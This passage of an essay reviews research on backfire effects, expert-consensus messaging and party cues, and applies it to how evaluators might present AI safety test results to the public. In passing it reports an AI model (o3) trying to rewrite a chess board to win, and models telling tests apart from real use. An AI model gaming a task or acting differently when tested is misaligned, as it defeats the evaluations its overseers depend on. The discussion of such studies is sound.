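Critics objected that some corrections addressed what a politician had implied rather than what they had literally said. For example, Hillary Clinton had spoken of an "epidemic of gun violence", and the correction pointed out that gun violence had fallen by about half over two decades. Wood replied that his team had tested literal corrections separately and found the same pattern.

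Wood told Poynter that participants were especially willing to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side, so the study does not show that people are impartial. This uneven willingness fits the bias in the gun-control data experiments, but people can be slower to accept unwelcome facts and still move toward them. The tasks also differed, because participants in the gun-control experiments had to work out for themselves what a table showed, whereas people reading a correction are given the answer.

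### Moving in parallel

An AI evaluation more often adds new evidence to an open question than corrects a false claim, so experiments by Guess and Coppock are a closer match than studies of corrections. Guess and Coppock measured people's views on gun control, the minimum wage or the death penalty, then randomly assigned them to see evidence or arguments for one side, both sides or neither.

The death penalty experiment adapted the 1979 materials and added the comparisons the original lacked. Participants read two invented research reports, which could both favor the death penalty, both count against it, or be mixed or inconclusive. A later list of corrections, *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, gives the sample size as 686 and leaves the conclusions unchanged. On a seven-point scale, people who read two favorable reports believed more strongly that the death penalty reduces crime than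 people who read two unfavorable ones. The difference was about one point among both supporters and opponents of the death penalty.

Coppock's work centers on this pattern. His dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), draws on 20 survey experiments, and its title summarizes his view of how people respond to political information. He develops the idea in his book *Persuasion in Parallel*, where he argues that groups whose views start far apart tend to move in the same direction, by similar amounts, when they see the same evidence.

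An invented example shows why this is easy to miss. Suppose two groups rate the danger of AI models from 0 to 100, and both then read the same alarming test result:

| Invented scores | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| After, if they move in parallel | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| After, if B moves less | 75 | 42 | 33 |
| After, if B backfires | 75 | 35 | 40 |

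If both groups move toward the evidence by the same amount, the gap stays at 30 points, and someone who looks only at the gap will conclude that the report had no effect. If B moves less than A, the gap widens even though both groups moved toward the evidence. A newspaper might well describe that as backfire, but it calls for a different response than actual backfire would, because B was still persuadable.

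Groups do not always move by such similar amounts. In the minimum wage experiment, which had 1,169 participants, seeing two videos in favor of an increase raised the hourly minimum that people preferred by about $1.40 among those who already supported an increase and by 60 cents among opponents, compared with seeing one video on each side. Two videos against an increase lowered it by $1.70 among supporters and 70 cents among opponents. Both groups moved in the direction of the arguments they heard, but supporters moved more than twice as far.

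The gun control experiment took place in June 2016, within weeks of a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida, and used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 people. Most of its effects were close to zero. In the clearest one, evidence against gun control reduced support for stricter laws by about 7 points among people who had favored them, whereas a backfire theory predicts that their support would increase.

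Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the evidence, and the exception was too small to distinguish from zero. Only 11 of the 24 were statistically significant, so the experiments are much better evidence against backfire than for strong persuasion. Guess and Coppock acknowledge that an average can hide individuals who moved away from the evidence. They speculate that backfire might still occur where opponents routinely insult each other, conditions that a calm online survey does not reproduce. A politically charged AI report could be received in conditions closer to those.

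### How unreliable answers can look like backfire

Researchers kept finding backfire even though it is rare. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, trace much of it to the way people answer surveys. They call a question reliable if people who have learned nothing new give much the same answer when asked again. Someone who has never thought about whether Marmite, a British spread, contains meat might rate her belief that it does at 3 out of 10 today and 6 in three weeks. If she reads a correction in between, the correction will appear to have backfired, although she was guessing both times.

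To test this, they asked participants to rate their belief in 21 false claims from 0 to 10, corrected the claims for one group, and asked everyone to rate them again three weeks later. In the first experiment, with 388 people, an average of 13 percent of those who had seen corrections raised their rating of a given claim by at least two points, compared with 24 percent of those who had seen none. Without the uncorrected group, the 13 percent would have looked like evidence that corrections backfire.

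The claims with the least reliable answers had the most apparent backfire. Differences in reliability accounted for 37 percent of the variation in backfire between claims in the first experiment and 53 percent in the second, which had 532 participants. How important people considered a claim made no detectable difference. Corrections of strongly believed claims were no more likely to backfire, contrary to the theory that backfire comes from defending cherished beliefs. However, the participants were ordinary online volunteers, and probably few were committed to a conspiracy theory or a movement.

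An earlier review by some of the same researchers found that 81 percent of reported backfires came from studies that measured belief with a single question, although single questions made up only half of the measures reviewed. Nyhan and Reifler's Iraq experiment also used a single question. They asked it only once, so people changing their answers over time could not have caused the backfire, but a noisy question makes chance differences more likely in a group of 33.

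Many people have no settled view of AI, so some will give a more dismissive answer in a second survey regardless of what they read in between. A tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that the report caused the change.

### The exceptions that remain

Some of the better evidence for backfire comes from studies of vaccines. Guess and Coppock cite a 2014 experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, in which correcting a misperception about vaccines made people who were already wary of them less willing to vaccinate, and a 2015 study that replicated it. A 2017 study by Kathryn Haglin did not reproduce the 2015 result, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues list it among the failures to find backfire. Unlike the Iraq experiment, which measured belief in a factual claim, the vaccine studies that found backfire found it in willingness to vaccinate. A parent can accept that a vaccine does not cause a disease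 and still decide against it for other reasons.

Studies still report possible backfire effects. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, a replication study, found some sign that a message meant to encourage environmentally friendly behavior weakened left-wing participants' intentions to act. The paper suggests that measurement error, or participants guessing the aim of the study, might explain the result. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, a study of fact-checks about the Olympics, calls backfire a "hypothesized phenomenon".

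Nyhan has come to much the same view. He calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice", and he helped run one of the later experiments that failed to find them. His judgment carries some extra weight because researchers seldom do so much to undercut the finding that made them well known.

### Why false beliefs last anyway

In 2015, 42 percent of Americans still believed that US troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Nyhan argues that false beliefs can persist even when corrections work, because the effects are often temporary and many of the people who need the corrections never see them.

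His best example is the false claim that Barack Obama was born outside the United States. When Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, the share of Americans who believed he was born there rose immediately. By 2012 it had fallen back to its earlier level, even though the evidence was about as conclusive as political evidence gets. People had seen the certificate once but could hear the rumor repeatedly, often from politicians they trusted.

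In experiments, the effects fade more slowly or only partly, perhaps because the experiments track people for only a few weeks. In the two studies where Guess and Coppock contacted participants again, the effects had shrunk but remained after at least ten days. The corrections by Swire-Thompson and colleagues were still reducing belief after three weeks. We can infer little from either finding about a report that a legislature takes up a year after publication.

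An even more basic problem is that people who read a false claim may never see the correction, whereas in an experiment everyone assigned to a correction sees it. Nyhan cites research on Americans' web browsing before the 2016 election, which found that only 3 percent of those who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check.

### Accepting a fact without changing an attitude

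Even people who accept and remember a fact may not change their minds about anything else. *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2020) tested fact-checks of Donald Trump during the 2016 campaign. After a fact-check of a misleading statement about crime, both his supporters and his opponents held more accurate beliefs about crime. But the fact-checks did not noticeably change how favorably people viewed him.

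This can be rational, because a voter may support a candidate for a dozen reasons, and learning that the candidate was wrong about crime statistics may weaken only one of them. Other people protect their opinion by reinterpreting the fact. Nyhan describes studies in which partisans accepted the facts but assigned blame for them in a way that suited their side. Someone could similarly accept that an AI model cheated at chess but blame the testers for telling it that it could not win by normal play.

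People can also accept a correction without changing their policy views. Wood and Porter told Poynter that people who had seen corrections held the same policy preferences as people who had not. In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, opponents moved about one point in their belief about deterrence but only about 0.2 points in their attitude to the death penalty, perhaps because many objected to it on moral grounds. Supporters moved about 0.7 points in attitude. Facts sometimes change opinions, but mostly when the opinions depend on them.

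### Whether to publish a result that some readers will resent

Fear of backfire is a poor reason for an evaluator to withhold a result. In the best experiments, when people changed their views, those on both sides usually moved toward the evidence. None of these experiments tested an AI evaluation, and few reproduced the hostility of a real political dispute, so a particular report could still make some readers surer of the view it contradicts. But people who learn that an evaluator withheld an alarming finding will have good reason to distrust its next report.

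A report is more likely to have a small effect and then be forgotten than to backfire. An evaluator who publishes in January for a vote in October should plan to present the finding again in September, ideally with results from newer models.

Evaluators who compare the parties' views before and after a report is published may conclude that it failed when both parties moved in parallel, because the gap between them remains. They may also mistake random changes in people's answers for backfire. A better test is to show the report to a randomly chosen half of a sample and then ask everyone the same questions. There should be several plainly worded questions, with separate ones about the finding and the policy.

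## The 97 percent climate consensus message and its use for AI

Few people can check an AI evaluation for themselves, so they may reasonably ask whether other experts accept it. Climate campaigners answer the same question by telling people that 97 percent of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. This message changes what people think about scientists much more than what they think about policy. It would also be hard to write a similar one about AI, because AI experts do not agree about catastrophe the way climate scientists agree about the cause of warming.

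### From a number to support for action

The theory behind the message is the gateway belief model, which van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) tested in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*. It describes a chain of changes:

1. Someone reads that 97 percent of climate scientists agree.
2. She raises her estimate of how many of them agree.
3. She becomes more convinced that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it.
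4. She worries about it more.
5. She becomes more supportive of action against it.

The message mentions neither worry nor policy, so the model predicts a smaller effect at each step.

The researchers surveyed 1,104 American adults, who answered questions on scales from 0 to 100 at the beginning and end. In between, 989 saw the 97 percent figure in one of ten formats, such as a sentence or a pie chart, while the other 115 read entertainment news. Compared with the news, the message raised people's estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 points.

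The researchers then estimated how strongly a change at one step went with a change at the next. For example, each extra point of estimated agreement went with 0.12 points more belief that climate change is happening. Multiplying these figures along the chain gives the changes that the model attributes to the message:

- Belief that climate change is happening: 12.8 × 0.12 ≈ 1.54 points.
- Belief that humans are causing it: 12.8 × 0.15 ≈ 1.92 points.
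- Worry: (12.8 × 0.07) + (1.54 × 0.07) + (1.92 × 0.13) ≈ 1.25 points.
- Support for action: (1.54 × 0.08) + (1.92 × 0.08) + (1.25 × 0.19) ≈ 0.51 points.

Even if every effect in the chain is real, a 13-point rise in perceived agreement raises support for action by about half a point on a 100-point scale.

In a larger replication, *The Gateway Belief Model*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019) divided 6,301 Americans almost equally between the message and a word-sorting task. They measured effects with *d*, the difference between the two groups divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

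| Measure | Average change with the message | Average change without it | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement (0 to 100) | +16.81 | +0.62 | 0.88 |
| Belief that global warming is happening (1 to 7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.14 |
| Belief that humans are causing it (1 to 7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.23 |
| Worry (1 to 7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1 to 7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.09 |

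All five differences were statistically significant, but their sizes varied widely. If the changes follow a bell curve and each person who saw the message is randomly paired with one who did not, a *d* of 0.88 means that the estimate of agreement would rise more for the person who saw the message in about 73 of 100 pairs. A *d* of 0.09 means that support for action would rise more for that person in about 53 of 100 pairs, compared with 50 if the message had no effect.

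In both studies, the message raised Republicans' or conservatives' estimates of scientific agreement more than those of Democrats or liberals, partly because conservatives started with lower estimates. In 2019 their average starting estimate was 62 percent, compared with 76 percent for liberals. But conservatives' own beliefs, worry and support did not reliably change more than those of liberals, so the two groups moved closer on what scientists think while remaining roughly as divided about climate change as before.

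### The dispute over the later steps

In *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* (2017), Kahan reanalyzed the data from the first study. He pointed out that the study's table of changes in belief, worry and support combined the people who saw the message with those who read the entertainment news, so readers could not tell whether the message had made any difference. When he separated the groups, support for action had risen about 2.1 points more among those who saw the message, and belief that climate change is happening had risen about 2.5 points more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The message had a statistically significant effect on worry and belief in human causation, but it explained less than 1 percent of the variation in either.

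Kahan also doubted the answers on human causation. The question told people to assume that climate change is happening, so someone who thinks the climate is not changing could give a higher answer without having changed their mind.

His main objection was to the causal chain, because the study randomized who saw the message but not whose estimate of scientific agreement rose. Some people may give higher answers to every question the second time they see it. Their estimate of agreement and their belief in climate change would then rise together, even if they had only read a story about a *Star Wars* cartoon in between. In the model, this would look as if one change had caused the other.

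In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach replied that a message can work through a chain of small steps even when its total effect on the last step is too small to detect. They attributed the weak results for belief and support mainly to the small control group. They also said that an earlier version of their model included direct links from the message to every later step, which they dropped because the message had no further detectable effect after they accounted for perceived agreement.

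Kahan was right that the 2015 paper claimed too much. The 2.1-point difference in support has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the true effect could have been anywhere from slightly negative to nearly five points. The study therefore could not show whether the message increases support.

The replication had 27 times as many people in its control group, and it did find an effect on support. Kahan had already complained that enlarging a sample until a trivial effect becomes significant confuses statistical significance with importance. That warning is fair, but a large sample is also the only way to learn how small an effect is, in this case 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. The replication does not answer his objection to the causal chain, because it too randomly assigned only the message. We know that the message slightly increases support, but not that it does so by changing what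 people think scientists believe.

The exchange also weakened the case for Kahan's own theory. Van der Linden and colleagues interpreted his work on group loyalty as predicting that consensus messages would polarize the public, but neither experiment found this. Even in Kahan's reanalysis, the only significant party difference in the message's effect was that Republicans raised their estimate of scientific agreement more than Democrats did.

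### Results from other experiments and countries

Later reviews found a similar pattern. *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (van Stekelenburg et al., 2022), a preregistered meta-analysis, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message had an average effect of 0.55 on perceived agreement among scientists and 0.12 on belief in the scientific facts, on a scale almost identical to *d*. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) combined 20 experiments with 19,200 participants and found an average effect of 0.09 on climate attitudes. Some conservatives may feel reactance, which is irritation at seemingly being told what to think, but the effect of the messages did not differ significantly by party, and there was no sign of a backfire effect.

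Most of these experiments took place in the United States. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents, mostly through social media. The 97 percent message had an effect of 0.47 on perceived scientific agreement, 0.06 on belief that climate change is happening, 0.10 on belief that humans are causing it, and 0.05 on worry. Its effect on support for public action was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The participants were unusually well educated, and their average estimate of scientific agreement was already about 85 percent, so the message may have a larger effect on people who know less.

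As in the American studies, right-leaning participants raised their estimates of the scientific consensus more than left-leaning ones did, because they started lower. But Većkalov and colleagues add that if a left-leaning and a right-leaning person start with the same estimate, the left-leaning person will probably raise it more. Politics still affects how people respond to the message, and comparing the averages for each side hides this.

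Two newer papers did find that the message increased support for action. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) combined nine studies with 12,975 participants. It fitted the same chain of steps, so Kahan's doubt about the later links applies here too. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2025), a preregistered replication with 1,506 people in China, only partly confirmed the chain. The evidence is weaker for vaccines. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that a consensus message raised perceived agreement by about 10 points, but did not find that this made people more supportive of vaccination.

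These effects were measured soon after people read one message, usually with nobody contradicting it. Kahan cites an experiment by Deryugina and Shurchkov in which the message made Americans more likely to think that humans were changing the climate, but the effect had become undetectable six months later. Opponents can also weaken the message immediately. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, researchers showed people the consensus message with a real petition that denied any consensus existed, and the petition canceled most of the message's benefit. Warning people about such tactics beforehand preserved up to two thirds of that benefit.

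A consensus message is therefore a good way to correct mistaken beliefs about what experts think, but it will probably do very little to win votes for a law.

### What AI experts agree on

The 97 percent figure measures agreement among a defined group of experts on a precise claim, and researchers have checked it with surveys of scientists and reviews of published papers. The claim is only that humans are changing the climate, not how bad the result will be. When researchers asked authors for the United Nations' climate panel whether climate change is a crisis, 88 percent said yes, according to Većkalov and colleagues. That is still a large majority, but agreement was lower on this question, which required a judgment about severity.

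Experts agree far less about catastrophic risk from AI than about climate change. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) reports that, at the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, considers it effectively zero. In the largest survey of the field, which the research group AI Impacts sent to researchers who had published at a major machine learning conference, roughly 40 percent gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 percent. That would be alarming for any technology, but most respondents did not give that answer, and those who did may still have thought catastrophe unlikely.

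Field surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Seventy-seven percent agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 120 percent, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think a risk deserves researchers' concern and also that other people exaggerate it. Forty-two percent agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to worry about. Campaigners on either side could therefore quote a result from this survey to support their position.

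Field found two clusters of belief. One group regarded AI as a tool that humans can always switch off, and the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. Those least worried about catastrophe also knew least about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would be a good place to start.

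That may be true, but the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes experts more worried, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the fellowship program Field was affiliated with. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people and about nine in ten did not reply, so even the 77 percent is a rough guide to what the profession thinks. Both surveys also predate the models of 2026, and Field warns that AI is changing so fast that results from only a few years earlier may no longer hold.

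### What signatures can show

Advocates often use joint statements as evidence of agreement. In May 2023, many of the best-known figures in AI, including the heads of several leading companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement shows that people within the field share the concern. But it gives no probability, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1 percent and another who puts it at 50 percent could both sign in good faith.

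The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a more demanding statement in October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed it. So did Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Barack Obama and Joe Biden.

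That list is good evidence that worry about AI is not confined to one party, but it is poor evidence of expert agreement because Bannon, Beck and Rice are not AI researchers. The statement is also a policy demand rather than a finding. Its wording implies that scientists do not yet agree that superintelligence can be built safely, not that they agree it will be a disaster.

A list of signatures also leaves out the people who read the statement and declined to sign, so a thousand names could represent nearly all of a profession or a small part of it. The petition in the climate experiment was also a list of signatures, and its organizers used it to deny a consensus that existed. Offering signatures as proof of a consensus on AI invites opponents to collect their own.

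The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closer to what climate scientists have, because it is a broad expert review of the evidence. It can support a statement such as "a major international review found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use", but not a claim that experts expect humans to lose control of AI, since the report records wide disagreement about how likely that is.

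### Agreement about a test and agreement about catastrophe

AI experts can often settle what happened in a particular test, but much of their disagreement is about what the result means for the future. In the chess experiment, for example, even critics such as Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 tried to rewrite the board, and other researchers can check this against the game records. Judging whether the behavior makes a catastrophe likely requires assumptions about how fast AI will improve, how much control companies will give it and how well safeguards will work.

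Communicators can easily go from saying that experts agree about a test to saying that they agree about catastrophe. "Experts agree that AI models deceive people" might be a fair summary of several tests, but a senator may later repeat it in a speech as "experts agree that AI is out of control". A reader who then looks up Field's survey will find that 43 percent of respondents considered the risks overstated, and may conclude that the tests were exaggerated too.

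People may also interpret expert agreement differently. *Learning from and about scientists* (2024) proposes that a consensus message informs people about climate scientists as well as about the climate. Someone who trusts scientists may take near-unanimity as strong evidence, while someone who distrusts them may take it as a sign of conformity. Suspicion of conformity could be more common with AI, because Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, according to research covered in ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. That suspicion has some basis, because if fifty researchers rely on the same three experiments, their agreement adds little evidence beyond those experiments.

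### The 2026 experiments on consensus about AI

Researchers have begun to test consensus messages about AI, but so far mainly about its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments by a team from the University of Maryland, Texas Tech and Stony Brook. The messages led people to perceive more agreement among scientists. That perception was associated with more favorable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it. The effects depended on "collective scientific efficacy", roughly how much people believe scientists can achieve together.

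These experiments suggest that the first step of the gateway model works for AI as well as for climate change, but they do not show that a message about danger would work. The researchers tested support for AI, and the emotion linking the message to that support was hope, whereas a warning would have to work through worry. Someone who believes that scientists can achieve great things together might respond to a warning by trusting them to solve the problem. The effects on support were also indirect, so Kahan's objection about climate change applies here too, because participants were randomly assigned to see the message but not to feel hopeful.

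The experiments show that people who promote AI can use the same technique as people who warn about it. One group could announce that scientists agree AI will do great good, and another that scientists agree it is dangerous. The climate petition suggests that these claims could largely cancel each other out, even if one is better supported.

### Why an invented consensus would fail

No survey supports a figure like 97 percent for the claim that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Using one in a campaign would mean telling people something false, which is reason enough not to do it. The claim would also be easy to attack, since opponents would only need to name a few prominent skeptics or quote the surveys. The climate figure survived years of attacks because people who checked it found it was right.

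Using the real numbers would be honest but might not persuade anyone. *The gateway (mis)belief model* describes an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen in which people supported environmental policies less when told that 80 percent of scientists agreed than when told that 98 percent did. Većkalov and colleagues tested a longer message, which added that 88 percent of climate experts consider climate change a crisis. It worked no better than the 97 percent message alone. They suggest that 88 percent may be too low to convince people, and Field's figure is only 77 percent.

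An accurate figure could reduce concern. Consensus messages work by correcting people who underestimate agreement. If a reader already assumes that 90 percent of AI researchers think their field should be concerned about catastrophe, telling her that one survey found 77 percent will probably lower her estimate. Something similar could have happened in the 27-country test, where German participants slightly overestimated how many experts call climate change a crisis. Before using any figure about AI experts, a communicator should find out what the audience already believes.

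It is safer to report agreement about the test itself and to say who agrees, so that skeptical readers can check the claim. Acceptance by a known critic is stronger evidence than another signature from someone already worried, because the critic would have been quick to point out a flaw. For the chess result, a tester could accurately write that researchers who criticize this kind of study accept that o3 tried to rewrite the board in most games, and that experts disagree about what this implies for more powerful systems.

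## Party leaders and same-party messengers in vaccine and climate campaigns

A reader who doubts every scientist who signed a statement may still listen to a politician he votes for. The COVID-19 vaccines gave political scientists an unusual chance to test this. In October 2021, 91 percent of American Democrats had taken a vaccine, but only 62 percent of Republicans had. Donald Trump had recommended the vaccines on Fox News, so researchers could show skeptics a party cue (information about where a party or its leader stands) that matched the scientists' advice.

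A cue from a party leader can change what people do or say without changing what they believe. A Trump supporter might get vaccinated on Trump's advice while still thinking the vaccine useless, or tell a pollster that he will because it seems the loyal answer. In a 2015 study, John Bullock and colleagues paid Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. This suggests that partisans often give answers they do not fully believe. A vaccination campaign only needs people to get vaccinated, but someone presenting an AI evaluation needs readers to believe the result, because those who accept it only on a leader's word may stop accepting it when the leader does.

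### Trump's endorsement as a YouTube ad

Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, turned news clips of Trump's endorsement of the vaccine into a 27-second ad. They had reason to think he would be persuasive, because in their survey of unvaccinated Republicans in August and September 2021, 40 percent had a great deal of confidence in Trump's advice about the vaccine, compared with 23 percent for their own doctor and 11 percent for the scientific community.

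The researchers could not see which viewers got vaccinated, so they randomized whole counties. They took 2,168 counties where no more than half of residents were fully vaccinated, leaving out the most populous, and chose 1,083 at random to receive the ad. It ran on YouTube for the second half of October 2021 and reached about 6 million people. YouTube's software placed it most often on the Fox News channel. The researchers then compared how fast first doses increased in the counties that had reported their data, 1,014 with the ad and 1,018 without it.

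Larsen and colleagues estimated that the ad led to 103 extra first doses in the average county, but the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 52 fewer doses to 257 more. If the ad had no effect, chance would produce an increase of at least 103 doses about 10 percent of the time. The researchers tested only for an increase because they thought it implausible that the ad would deter anyone from getting vaccinated. The more usual test, which allows for a change in either direction, would give about 19 percent.

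The campaign led to an estimated 104,036 additional doses across all the treated counties. It cost $96,409, or about 93 cents per additional dose. At the low end of the researchers' 90 percent range, each additional dose would have cost about $59, and a 95 percent range includes no effect.

The central estimate is probably too high. It implies one extra vaccination for every 58 people who saw the ad, although only about 12 percent of viewers watched to the end. Larsen and colleagues cite a review of 40 field experiments in which political ads had an average effect of zero. They also adjusted for differences in growth between large and small counties, a change they disclosed but had not planned before the campaign. When they measured vaccinations as a share of the population and gave larger counties more weight, the result was not statistically significant even by their looser standard.

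The ad was cheap enough that it may be worth running even on weak evidence. But the experiment cannot show that Trump made the difference, because no county saw a similar ad with a doctor or an actor. The ad also seemed to work better in counties where Trump had won less than 69 percent of the vote than in his strongest counties, though this difference is also uncertain. Larsen and colleagues suggest that neighbors in very conservative places put more pressure on people to refuse the vaccine. Crowds of Trump's supporters booed him that fall when he endorsed it. A leader's approval may not protect people from the social penalty for dissent that Kahan describes if their friends and neighbors still impose it.

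### What people said they would do

The YouTube experiment measured actual vaccinations, while most other studies of Trump's endorsement relied on honest survey answers. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (2021), Sophia Pink and colleagues showed unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement from Trump, one from Joe Biden, or neither. Those who saw Trump's endorsement reported vaccination intentions 7 percent higher than those who saw Biden's and 5.7 percent higher than those who saw neither.

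The increase seemed to depend on participants thinking that Republican politicians wanted them to get vaccinated. James Druckman, one of the researchers, said in Northwestern University's *Want to vaccinate more Americans* (2021) that participants followed the cue because "they would do what they were told". He is describing obedience, which doesn't require learning anything about how well a vaccine works.

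Other surveys differ on how much Trump's endorsement helped. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, showed unvaccinated Trump voters a video of Trump, a video of facts from a public health expert, or neither. Those who saw the Trump video were 85 percent more likely than those who saw neither to say "yes" rather than "no" to getting vaccinated. But the study had only 387 participants across the three groups, so the figure is rough. *Can targeted messages reduce COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy*, a trial with unvaccinated people in April 2021, found only mixed evidence that Trump was especially persuasive to conservatives. The paper's explanation is that by then the most willing people had already been vaccinated and opinions had hardened.

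*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, ten with 85,191 Americans, and shows that an endorsement can put off the other party's supporters. In October 2020, before any vaccine was available, the researchers asked people how likely they would be to take one and told some of them that Trump had endorsed it. His endorsement lowered the share who said they were likely to take a vaccine by 9 percentage points on average. It made Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised the share by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties.

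This need not contradict the YouTube result, because the audiences were different. By October 2021 most Democrats were already vaccinated, and Larsen and colleagues think it likely that a disproportionate share of the ad's viewers were Republicans, so there were fewer people Trump could discourage from getting vaccinated. A published AI evaluation reaches both parties, so if a tester recruits a senator to present it, the senator's opponents will hear about it too.

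Messengers from people's own party did not always succeed either. In April 2021, endorsements by Biden and Barack Obama each lowered intentions to get vaccinated by about 10 points among people who were still unvaccinated, with no clear difference between Democrats and Republicans. Baxter-King and colleagues, who had not expected this, suggest that the remaining unvaccinated Democrats may have had weak ties to their party, or that people may have taken the need for an endorsement as a bad sign about the vaccine.

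Plain information divided people less. In June 2021, support for a mask rule rose by 6 points, about equally across the parties, after people learned that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, recommended it. In 2022, a warning about a winter surge and a statement of what boosters could prevent raised intentions to get a booster by 8 points, again without a partisan split. In two other experiments, however, details about the contagious Delta variant had no detectable effect on unvaccinated people, so information is the safer choice but may do nothing. The analyses were not preregistered, and apart from the mask questions, the experiments measured only stated intentions.

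### Party labels against policy details

Many political scientists would have expected the party label to matter more than the information. One reason is Geoffrey Cohen's *Party Over Policy* (2003), a set of four experiments with college students. In the first, strongly liberal and strongly conservative students read a realistic news report about a welfare proposal. One version of the proposal was more generous than any real American program, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child, full medical insurance and paid college tuition. The other was harsher than any, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Cohen also varied whether 95 percent of House Democrats or 95 percent of House Republicans reportedly supported the proposal.

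On a seven-point scale, liberals gave the proposal an average of 5.5 when Democrats backed it and 3.2 when Republicans did. Conservatives gave it 5.5 when Republicans backed it and 2.7 when Democrats did. Whether the benefits were generous or harsh did not change which group liked the proposal more. The students denied that their party had influenced them much, and rated the details of the policy as far more important to their opinion than what the typical Democrat or Republican believed. Druckman's participants may not have known why they followed Trump either.

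The experiment is weaker evidence for blind loyalty than it appears. Only 72 students remained in the analysis, and Cohen had picked them for their strong views. The reasons given for the proposal also changed with the party label. When Democrats supported the proposal, a Democrat in the article praised it for easing the burden on the poor. When Republicans supported it, a Republican said that it covered people's needs without undermining the work ethic.

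In Cohen's last experiment, the party label changed what people assumed the policy would do and which moral values they associated with it. The students' stated views therefore seem more like a change of belief than a show of loyalty. Some of that change may be reasonable, since someone who learns that nearly all of her party's legislators support a bill can sensibly guess that it contains things she would like.

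In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) tested whether people rely on such guesses because experimenters tell them so little. He gave partisans fuller descriptions of health care proposals along with the parties' positions. Party cues still influenced them, but policy content generally mattered at least as much.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope returned to the case for loyalty in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues, so the researchers could truthfully tell participants that he supported either one. Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told was his, even when it was the liberal one. But participants saw a short policy statement with no arguments, much as in the experiments Bullock had criticized. This loyalty also seems to have limits, since *Does issue importance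 attenuate partisan cuetaking* found that people resist a cue in the "wrong" direction on issues important to them.

Two more recent experiments help explain why the results vary so much. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, gave some Americans factual details about policies and had others think harder about the policies. The details weakened the influence of party cues, but thinking harder did not. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), a summary of the research, cautions that some people may use policy details only to work out which position suits their group. Even so, a tester would do better to say exactly what an AI model did than to urge readers to keep an open mind.

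Ordinary news contains more of this detail than most experiments do. According to the political science website Poliscidata, researchers took 70 real news articles about political proposals and removed the party cues from one copy of each. The cues had mostly modest effects on the opinions of the 12,177 Americans who took part.

### Arguments that a party's own leader opposes

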